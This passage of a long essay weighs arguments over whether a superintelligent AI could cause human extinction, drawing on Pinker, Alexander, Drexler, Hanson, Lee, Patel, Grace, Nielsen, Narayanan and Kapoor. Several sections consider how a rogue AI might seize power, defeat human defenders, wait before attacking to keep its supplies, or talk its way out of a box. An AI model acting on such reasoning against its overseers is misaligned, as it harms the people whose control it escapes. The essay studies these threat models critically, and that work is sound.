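He then reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, GPT-5 could solve harder ones, and an internal OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker noted that models still failed to infer that someone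 alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

Pinker's forecasts were too pessimistic. In 2022 he also observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, and people now use its successors for all three. But he was more careful than Alexander suggests. On whether each new model would avoid the blunders of the last, he wrote in his 2022 essay, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and added that success would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. The argument about mechanisms can hold even if his forecasts were wrong.

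Alexander's sequence of models also proves less than it seems to, because a series can keep rising without ever passing a given level. The series 50, 75, 87.5 and so on gets closer to 100 at every step but never reaches it. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually flatten out, but says nobody has a compelling reason to expect that just below the human level. This is a fair reply about any single ability, and models have already passed people at many. But premise 1 covers every domain that matters, and AI's average performance can keep rising while it still trails the best humans in one of them.

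Alexander's other reply draws on Pinker's own subject. Researchers have found something like *g* in rats. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland found it in primates, and Evan MacLean and colleagues extended a similar result to birds. Alexander suggests that general ability across species may depend on something as basic as the number of neurons. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models best at translating languages are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in the extra skills.

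The animal studies vary in how much they support him. In rats, as in people, the factor describes differences between individuals of one species. Reader and colleagues compared 62 primate species, using published reports of behaviour such as tool use and innovation. MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species of mammals and birds on two self-control tasks, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about general intelligence. These studies are evidence that correlated abilities are not unique to humans, but they don't show whether machines' abilities will be correlated too.

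Pinker and Alexander may both be right about what *g* is. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if there is no general ability. He imagined a mind with many small, independent abilities, and tests that each drew on a large random sample of them. Any two tests would share some abilities, so their scores would correlate. In such a mind intelligence would be a set of mechanisms, as Pinker believes, but anything that improved most of the mechanisms at once would improve performance almost everywhere, as Alexander expects. Training larger models on more data may have this effect. Even so, an AI that improved at almost everything might not become the best at everything, just as a pentathlon champion would lose to a specialist swimmer.

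Some critics object to measuring intelligence at all. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, recalls the psychologist Edwin Boring's admission in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and argues that nobody has ever justified the assumption that it comes in quantities. The threat argument can manage without that assumption. Let *aᵢ* be an AI's performance in domain *i*, and *hᵢ* the performance of the best human. The AI is superhuman in every domain if

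aᵢ > hᵢ for every i

To judge whether an AI is superhuman at everything, people need a way to compare its performance with that of humans in each domain, which is easy in chess and hard in politics. They don't have to add the scores together or explain what the scores have in common.

Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute on November 23 with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. Pinker remarks that 2027, the forecast's most likely year at publication, was about six weeks away, but the extinction in the passage he quotes takes place in mid-2030. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026) gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir. Robbins also asked a good question, "Smarter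 at what?", in response to Alexander's fear of a machine smarter than humans.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some critics think mathematics has already ruled out an all-round intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet argued this in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. David Wolpert proved the version for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search and optimisation in 1997.

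There are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for assigning "yes" or "no" to each of eight cases. Suppose a learner sees the answers to seven cases and has to predict the eighth. Exactly two of the 256 rules fit those seven answers, and they disagree about the eighth. If every rule is equally likely, even the most advanced AI has only a 50% chance of being right, whatever method it uses.

Wolpert and Macready's result has the same structure. Let *f* be a problem, *m* the number of solutions a method has tried, and *d* the list of results it has obtained. For any two search methods *A* and *B* that never try the same solution twice,

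Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

where each sum runs over every possible *f*. A method that does better than its rival on some problems must do worse on others by exactly enough to cancel the advantage.

The theorems are correct, but they give every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn. Of all possible black-and-white images with a million pixels, fewer than one in a thousand can be described in at least 11 bits fewer than a full list of the pixels. The rest look like static. A scanned page of text usually compresses to a small fraction of its original size. The images people care about are a tiny, orderly minority, and a method designed for orderly images can outperform others on practically all of them. The tradeoff is poor performance on static, which doesn't matter in practice.

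The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to brains. Averaged over all possible problems, a person does no better than a frog. Yet people outdo frogs at mathematics, engineering and chess, so the theorems don't rule out a machine that outdoes people in every domain that matters. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his 2017 reply to Chollet, saying that the real universe is far more orderly than the average over all possible ones.

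Critics can still draw a weaker conclusion from the theorems, which is that every learner has to favour some kinds of pattern over others and so has blind spots somewhere. But the theorems do not show where those blind spots are, or whether any are in a domain that matters for mass harm.

Pinker wrote in 2022 that no logician had ever outlined what general intelligence would consist of. In fact the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a formal measure in 2007, which avoids the problem of patternless worlds by giving simpler ones more weight:

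Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V is the agent's expected reward in each. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. The measure is of little practical use, because no computer can calculate K in general and the choice of programming language affects the scores. But it defines general ability precisely without requiring success at everything.

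### General or universal intelligence

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued about the same distinction in December 2025. LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people think of themselves as general only because they cannot imagine most of the problems they cannot solve. Machines are far better than people even at chess, a game people invented.

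Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system must specialise to some degree. He called a system general if its design allows it to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considered human brains and today's large AI models approximations of such a system. He noted that people invented chess and built jet airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

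LeCun answered that much of the disagreement was about vocabulary, but that practical efficiency mattered too. A trained person with unlimited pens and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but would be hopelessly slow at most of them. He supported this with a calculation about eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries a simple on-or-off signal, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and the number of ways to sort them into "yes" and "no" is

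2^(2^1,000,000)

LeCun then assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ connections and that 32 bits can describe each one. On those assumptions, at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains are possible, so people could perform only a vanishingly small share of all conceivable visual tasks.

The arithmetic shows that people are not universal, but Hassabis had not claimed that they were. Nor does it weaken premise 1, because if people are narrow specialists, a machine has fewer things to be good at before it outdoes them. LeCun has often said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, though he expects this to require different methods from today's language models and doubts that it will be dangerous.

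### Many specialists instead of one mind

Even if an all-round AI is possible, companies might have no reason to build one. Pinker asked in 2022 who would care whether the best self-driving system was also a good babysitter. The engineer Eric Drexler had already developed a much fuller version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

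Drexler proposed that advanced AI would consist of many services, each doing a limited task with limited resources and time. One might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check the designs for faults. AI research also consists of such tasks, so services could speed it up without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, because it would include the service of creating new services. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligence could, but no single agent would have all those abilities and use them for its own goals.

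His proposal accepts that AI could exceed people in every domain, but holds that no single system has to do so. This matters because a narrow service is easier to test and has less scope for a plan of its own. It matters less if the danger comes from a person, since someone with access to every service could combine them. Customers also may not want to combine services themselves. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that systems which act on their own would beat tools in the market because they save people from managing each step.

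The economist Robin Hanson came to a similar view for different reasons. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He argued that human and chimpanzee brains have much in common, yet fairly modest changes had given humans an advantage at almost everything. A few design improvements might do the same for a machine.

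Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from a vast number of small, specific pieces of knowledge, which no single group could accumulate alone. Companies buy tools from one another and copy one another's ideas, so one group's breakthrough tends to benefit the whole economy. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's ideas changed the world, but his team did not get far ahead of everyone else.

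Hanson also estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He thought machines as capable as people could cause another jump, with doubling times of weeks or months, but he expected a large part of the economy to share in it. So Hanson, like Drexler, accepts that machines may outdo people very widely, but he doubts that a single machine would outdo everyone else combined.

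### What general models and agent teams have changed

Since then, companies have mostly built general models. The system that translates a contract can usually also explain it, write software and plan a holiday. Training one model on an enormous range of text turned out to be a good way to produce many skills at once, including some that its makers did not aim for. One answer to Pinker's question about the babysitter is that companies want breadth because it takes little extra effort to get and because practical jobs rarely stay within one field. The spread of general models also counts against Drexler's expectation that the basic components would be specialists.

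Driving is a partial exception. In 2022 Pinker gave it as an example of a single task that AI would take years, if not decades, to master. By November 2026, according to Fortune, the robotaxi company Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Pinker underestimated the speed of progress, but the success came from engineering aimed at driving, much as he had said it would.

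Drexler's predictions about how people would organise AI were more accurate. Many companies now divide large jobs among teams of AI agents. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent split a question into parts for several other agents to work on at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, this system did 90% better than a single agent running the same model as the lead agent. It also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

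The division of labour was much like Drexler's, but unlike the workers he described, each of these agents ran on a general model and became a specialist only through its instructions. Users could move an agent to another field by changing those instructions. Such a team could combine distant fields, which is the ability that worries Yudkowsky. People can at least read the messages the agents pass to one another, so some of the transparency Drexler hoped for remains.

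Events since 2008 also support parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. The leading models needed huge investment, chips from a worldwide supply chain and text written by millions of people, rather than coming from a small project that surprised everyone. Several rival companies have also stayed fairly close together. All of this fits Hanson's account well. But a fairly simple training method, applied on a large scale, produced improvements in many fields at once, without thousands of separate inventions. That is nearer to what Yudkowsky expected. Events have not yet settled whether a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of the others.

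### How many domains are enough

MIRI defines a superintelligence as an AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". But an AI could cause mass harm without meeting that definition, so premise 1 covers only the domains that matter.

To find a route to serious harm that experts had missed, an AI would need to be superhuman at research in several sciences and at connecting them. It would also have to judge which untested ideas would work, because most clever ideas don't. To carry out a plan, it would need to keep a long project on course, correct its own mistakes, obtain money, materials and other people's cooperation, and avoid being stopped by defenders with AI of their own. Only the research clearly has to be superhuman. A competent organisation's level of skill might be enough for much of the rest, and the AI could get some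 of that skill from human helpers or other software.

One serious weakness could still make an AI's plan fail, because a plan can fail at any step. If the AI needed five abilities and had an independent 80% chance of managing with each, its chance of success would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If its chance with just one of them fell to 10%, the total would drop to about 4%. Uneven abilities are therefore reassuring when the AI is weak at something it needs and cannot get from anyone else.

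This list may be incomplete, so a defender of the argument cannot prove that these skills would be enough. But to rebut the argument, Pinker would have to name an ability on the list that machines will continue to lack, and explain why. His claim that every mechanism is good at some problems and bad at others does not identify one. Scientific reasoning is a poor candidate after the advances in mathematics that Alexander describes. Getting things done in practice is a better candidate, because experiments take time and other people can refuse to help.

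## The case that intelligence alone does not give the power to destroy

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, agrees with much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expects progress over the next decade to be fast enough that people should start taking superhuman AI seriously, and he accepts that nobody can train such a system to follow human instructions predictably. But in his response to the book, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, he says the weak part of the argument is premise 3, because he doubts that a superhuman AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone.

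Lee's main historical evidence is the Second World War. Brilliant physicists helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and brilliant mathematicians at Bletchley Park in England broke German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge because only governments could mobilise the resources to enrich uranium and intercept enemy messages. Lee thinks a rogue AI would have the same problem. In chess, both sides start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, but in the real world governments and large companies already control most of what an AI would need, and they won't want to give it up.

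This is a good argument that a clever machine would struggle to rule the world, but a weaker one that it could not help destroy the world. The physicists never governed anybody, but the bombs they designed destroyed two cities. Premise 4 also allows for harm done in pursuit of a user's goals, and an AI working for a hostile government would start with that government's money, laboratories and army. The material disadvantage Lee describes applies only to a machine acting without such a backer.

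### Why the cleverest people are not in charge

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also distinguishes intelligence from power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). When someone asked him what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concluded that he had accidentally defined power. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people are not the ones running the world.

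Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work with you. Trump can give orders because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate. Companies make AI more intelligent by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel thinks being good at those tasks is only weakly connected to gaining power. He doesn't deny that a machine could have a politician's skills.

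Defenders of the threat argument can answer part of Patel's objection by pointing out that their idea of superintelligence includes more than skill with abstract ideas. MIRI's definition includes economic and military ability, and an AI superhuman in every domain would be superhuman at politics too. But however skilled it was at politics, it would still need other people to give it authority, and they could refuse.

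Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that human power comes from society rather than from individual minds. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because he inherits what millions of other people discovered and built. A genius alive today lives much as Bob does. By the same reasoning, an AI twice as clever as any human would get a somewhat larger share of the technology everybody else uses, not technology twice as good.

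Grace applies this to weapons. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and John von Neumann's arrival did not let them finish almost immediately. Grace argues that if a new weapon takes that many people to build, one entity somewhat smarter than a person should not be expected to build a better one. Grace allows an exception for fields where everything depends on the few best minds. For example, if no human can solve mathematics problems above a certain difficulty, the first AI to solve one outdoes all of humanity, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician.

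The obvious reply is that nobody would run just one copy of such an AI. As Nielsen remarks, anyone who can create one artificial von Neumann can create an army of them. A commenter on Patel's essay imagined thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals, each with a great physicist's understanding and a successful politician's feel for people. Human groups need different people to supply those skills, and those people disagree with each other.

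This reply succeeds against any comparison between AI and a lone genius. Patel's own example supports it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, so he seems to accept that AIs could become powerful as a group. The reply is weaker against the Manhattan Project example. Most people on that project were building and running plants, and extra copies of a physicist would not have replaced the plants.

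### Three barriers to discovery

Nielsen suspects that recipes for ruin exist and that an AI could find them, but he also describes three barriers that might stop it.

The intellectual barrier is that some ideas may be too hard even for a superintelligence. Many problems in design and mathematical proof have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find. A machine could be far better than any human at almost all of these problems and still fall well short of solving them all.

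The resource barrier is the need for equipment, materials and money. The physicists who discovered the Higgs boson were extremely clever, but they still needed an enormous and expensive particle accelerator. Intelligence can reduce such costs. Better detectors, for example, probably made the Higgs boson cheaper to find, but they did not eliminate the cost.

Nielsen is particularly interested in the experimental barrier, the idea that being very clever doesn't remove the need for experiments. Experienced scientists raise this point in reply to some people who worry about AI and have written as though a superintelligence could speed up all of science just by thinking, a view Nielsen calls naive. He tries to work out when the need for experiments will hold a superintelligence back and when it won't.

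He imagines someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power who wants to practise medicine. This person might be able to deduce that molecules like DNA are possible, but not that human beings are made with them, because many other kinds of life would fit the same laws. The human body is the way it is because of how life happened to begin, what happened to our ancestors, and the surroundings each person grew up in, so someone has to observe it to learn how it works. The same applies to the Earth's climate, psychology and much of astronomy, which all depend on what has actually happened as well as on what could have happened.

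Lee reaches a similar conclusion from the book he is criticising. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". Earlier in the book, though, they argue that evolution is too complicated for anyone to predict, however clever. They say that if it ran again in similar circumstances, it would not produce the peacock's tail. Lee thinks no one could fully understand living things either, so a superintelligence would have to keep testing its ideas in slow, error-prone experiments. His comparison is imperfect, because anyone can examine an animal that already exists, but not one that has yet to evolve. Examining an animal still takes time, however, so his practical conclusion holds.

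The experimental barrier wouldn't stop an AI from making a discovery that needs only a new combination of known facts. Biologists, chemists and engineers have published an enormous number of observations, and no human has read more than a tiny part of them. Grace's best guess is that AI will be better than people at using this knowledge.

The barrier also does not apply where people already have very accurate theories. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. It was implicit in existing ideas about computation, and people discovered it by thinking, without laboratory experiments. Nielsen expects that many more such phenomena are implicit in present theories and that a superintelligence would eventually find them. He suggests that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins,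 is already close to this kind of discovery. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, so it also shows how much observation may have to come first.

For everything else, defenders reply that thousands of copies could run experiments in parallel. How much time this saves depends on how many of the steps must follow one another. Let *s* be the share of a research programme that has to happen in sequence, and *N* the number of teams. If the rest divides perfectly among the teams, the programme speeds up by a factor of

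1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a programme would take one team ten years, and a fifth of the work must happen in sequence. A thousand teams would finish in just over two years, and a million teams would finish only about three days sooner than that. Clever planning could reduce the number of steps, and fast thinking could shorten the gaps between them, but neither would speed up a culture that takes two weeks to grow.

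Parallel experiments weaken the barrier a great deal without removing it, but they make the resource barrier worse. Copying a mind that runs on a computer takes few resources, while a thousand teams doing physical experiments need a thousand sets of equipment, and suppliers might ask what it is for. The reply works best for experiments that a computer can simulate accurately, which are mostly in fields where the theory is already good.

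### The limit set by chaos

Some things stay unpredictable even for a mind with unlimited intelligence. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains why no real machine could come close to this.

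Their explanation is chaos in the mathematical sense, where small uncertainties grow exponentially. If you know the starting point of a chaotic system approximately, you can predict its approximate behavior only for a short time. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with three games. Almost anyone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better. Chess leaves a lot of room to improve on human play, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, neither a person nor a superintelligence could plan a shot beyond a few bounces. A superintelligence could beat people only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

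The arithmetic is short. Suppose that an error in the ball's position starts at size *e* and grows by a factor *k* at each bounce. After *n* bounces its size is *e* × *k*ⁿ, so it reaches size *L* when

n = ln(L/e) / ln(k)

Suppose, for illustration, that the error in a ball's predicted position grows fivefold at each bounce (k = 5) and starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. The error reaches one centimetre after about 11 bounces. If a superintelligence measured the starting position a thousand times more accurately, it would gain only about 4 more bounces (ln(1,000)/ln(5)). To double the original 11, it would have to measure a hundred million times more accurately. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know both where a ball is and how it is moving, and would prevent this well before it reached that accuracy.

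Weather is the standard real example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere did worse than guessing from historical averages. The brain may be another example, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. AI Impacts estimates that the resulting errors typically grow substantially in less than a second. Where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate possible copy would soon stop matching the original, so an AI could not rehearse a conversation on the copy to find words certain to work on the person.

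Some stories about superintelligence depend on this kind of foresight. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, which sets off a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous, and the mathematics supports this, because the plan would at some point depend on something no intelligence could predict.

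But few defenders need a plan like that. An agent that can keep adjusting its actions doesn't have to predict far ahead. AI Impacts points out that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, provided they adjust the seeding daily. Averages can also be predictable when single events are not, which is how a casino makes money from roulette. And chaos is sometimes too slow to matter. The movement of rock deep inside the Earth may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks errors in predicting it would take at least 100,000 years to grow substantially.

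Causing harm may also need less prediction than building something. A pinball player needs good judgement to keep the ball in play but none to lose it. Nielsen gives the example of some bacteria that had no intelligence and made no predictions. About 2.4 billion years ago, they evolved a way of using sunlight that released oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them and very likely caused a mass extinction.

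This reply defeats the chaos argument as a general defence, but it doesn't remove the experimental barrier. Evolution had an enormous number of attempts and no deadline, while an agent that wanted to cause a particular catastrophe would need its method to work within a few attempts. Getting a new technology to work is a building problem. An agent that has to keep correcting its course must also stay active, which gives people more chances to notice it.

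The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that because long-range prediction is so difficult, intelligence matters most for short-term tasks, and people advised by narrow AI could therefore compete with a superintelligence over the long term. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts this argument, because chief executives may have been chosen for other qualities, such as charisma, and because intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic conditions. It thinks the argument suggests that a superintelligence's advantage would be smaller than people expect, not that it would be close to zero.

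### Rival AIs and human defenders

Lee points out that anyone can avoid being outclassed by a chess computer by running a copy of the same program and playing the moves it recommends, which gives them about a 50% chance of winning. So for Lee the important question is whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly cleverer than the cleverest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. If one copy of a model went rogue, people could probably give other copies different goals and use them for defence.

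Grace also argues that if people keep getting the same abilities in the form of tools, an independent AI agent may never have an overwhelming lead on large and important tasks. An AI agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 who used AI. An independent agent would still have an advantage wherever events moved quickly. Grace adds that in many contests improvements on one side meet improvements on the other, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers.

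Rival AIs are a serious obstacle to an AI that tries to take control openly, but less of one to a single surprise attack. Lee calls chess a poor model of the real world, partly because both players can see the whole board, and the same criticism applies to his advice about borrowing the program. A defender's AI can recommend a good response only if it can detect that an attack is under way and see what the attacker has done. The defence also needs AI advisers that people can trust, which is a question about premise 4.

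An AI that attacked humanity would also need to maintain its own supplies. One of Lee's readers asked whether a superintelligence could carry out its attack with the electricity already available, or would have to spend a decade seeking planning approval for more. AI depends on chips, power stations and repairs, all of which people still provide, so an AI that killed them too early would soon stop working. A machine that wanted to survive would therefore have good reason to wait, but this would not restrain a machine or a human user that didn't care about surviving.

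### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest account of how institutions limit AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

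*AI as Normal Technology* argues that biology doesn't determine what humans can do. A summary of the paper describes people today as already superintelligent compared with their ancestors before technology, because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is another tool, so improving it increases what humans can do as well as what AI can do. Using it well also takes a long time. Factories needed about 40 years to get much out of electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings around it.

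In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a long chain of causes between an improvement in AI and any effect on society. A company has to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a machine could not remove them by improving its own design.

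Kapoor and Narayanan make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution on the African savannah would have made humans perfect forecasters. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that this missed their point, which was about modern experts with modern data and tools. They think such teams already get nearly all the accuracy that the available information allows. If the predictions hold, they will be evidence against an AI that can talk anyone into anything. But a catastrophe that depended on chemistry or computer security might not require unusual skill at forecasting or persuasion.

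The account has a larger gap as a reply to the threat argument. Electricity spread slowly because factory owners had to make it profitable, and new drugs arrive slowly because regulators demand evidence that they are safe. Someone who wanted to do harm would not need to make a profit or wait for approval. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that slow adoption is mainly an argument about the economy. For safety, they rely on a separate claim that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard.

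The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander's main response, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the limits would remain, but they accept in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Neither side can settle this by argument alone. Self-improvement could lower the intellectual barrier Nielsen describes, but it would not supply laboratories or persuade people to cooperate. However, such outside limits protect people only from dangers that are subject to them, and a recipe for ruin, which is cheap and easy by definition, would face few. Kapoor and Narayanan's account is strong if every route to mass harm needs a large organisation but much weaker if a recipe for ruin exists, so the dispute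 returns to premise 2.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were putting more emphasis on AI self-improvement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announces STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. The researchers still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they want society to become more resilient to AI's dangers.

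Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, but also people who identify an obstacle and stop there. If AI sped up the invention of drugs and clinical trials became the bottleneck, they would ask whether trials could be faster. This is sensible for medicine, but it also shows that some of the limits on AI are rules that people can change. People will often have good reasons to change them, to gain the benefits that the rules hold back.

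### Power that people hand over

An AI does not have to seize authority if people give it away. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets even Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of a chief executive's decisions, with Apple's Tim Cook as the example. The post asks what will be left for human brains to do if that happens.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a growing share of people's work will consist of controlling AI. Grace adds that people will sometimes prefer a less capable arrangement that they trust, since nobody can be sure what an AI system's values are. Early evidence from medicine is consistent with such caution. According to the guide in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, about 12% of American doctors surveyed in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. But those figures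 are old, and a second opinion leaves the doctor in charge.

Competition, however, pushes companies to remove human checks. If automated firms outcompete the rest, as Patel expects, a company that has a person check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Managers could then hand control to AI step by step without any AI tricking or threatening them. The Soviet "dead hand" system shows that a government may consider automating even the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

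The reply about voluntary handover therefore rebuts Lee's claim that an AI would start with a massive material disadvantage, because the AI might already be managing money, staff and laboratories by the time it could cause a catastrophe. That doesn't mean it could use them for mass harm. People can take back delegated power, at least if they notice the problem in time, and permission to run a company's advertising doesn't give an AI access to dangerous materials. The remaining protection depends on which decisions people hand over and whether they keep a practical way to reverse them.

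### Slower rather than impossible

Many of these critics are closer to the people they criticise than the public argument suggests. The philosopher Dan Williams, who broadly shares their position, calls it "responsible AI scepticism". Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the opposing view into three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each prediction includes both a direction of change and a claim about its speed and scale, and Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale.

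Part of the case for scepticism is that extraordinary events are rare, so people should demand strong evidence before expecting the fastest transformation in history within a few years. But Williams thinks people who expect this transformation have predicted AI's abilities better than many of their critics. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Williams knows of no decisive argument for scepticism and concludes that sceptics must take seriously the possibility that they are wrong.

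The forecasting record covers what AI can do, so it is weak evidence against Lee or Patel, who already expect AI to be very capable. Williams's distinction matters more because premise 3 has no time limit. If institutions, experiments and rival AIs only slow a superintelligence down, the premise could still come true, although people would have longer to prepare.

Even if an AI's abilities improved smoothly for years, danger could arrive suddenly when one of them became just good enough for a particular discovery. Physicists learned about the atom over several decades, but less than seven years passed between the discovery that uranium atoms split and the destruction of Hiroshima. Most of those years went into persuading governments and building factories. The gap would be much shorter for a discovery that needed neither.

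## Whether an outcome can be predicted when the methods cannot

People who predict that a superintelligence could kill most of humanity say that nobody can foresee how it would do it, so they can't support their prediction with anything like the calculations an engineer uses to show that a bridge will hold. Critics object that without knowing what the machine would do, nobody can say that it would succeed. Its plan might need a material that doesn't exist, an experiment that takes fifty years or a technician who refuses to help. Replying that "it would think of something" doesn't answer the objection, since that could also support a prediction that a superintelligence will travel faster than light.

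The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover, because anyone who could would already have made the discovery. If the route to mass harm depends on discoveries that only a superintelligence could make, Popper's argument seems to imply that nobody can forecast that harm scientifically.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that people could not predict the machine's actions, but deny that this makes the outcome unpredictable. Their example is Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human, which anyone can predict will win without being able to predict its moves. They expect an AI acting in the real world to achieve its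 goals more predictably as it gets smarter, even though its actions become harder to predict.

### Vinge's principle and Vingean uncertainty

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much smarter character would think of.

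Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had to give up predicting its moves in order to build something that played better than they did. One reader objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person examining one a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

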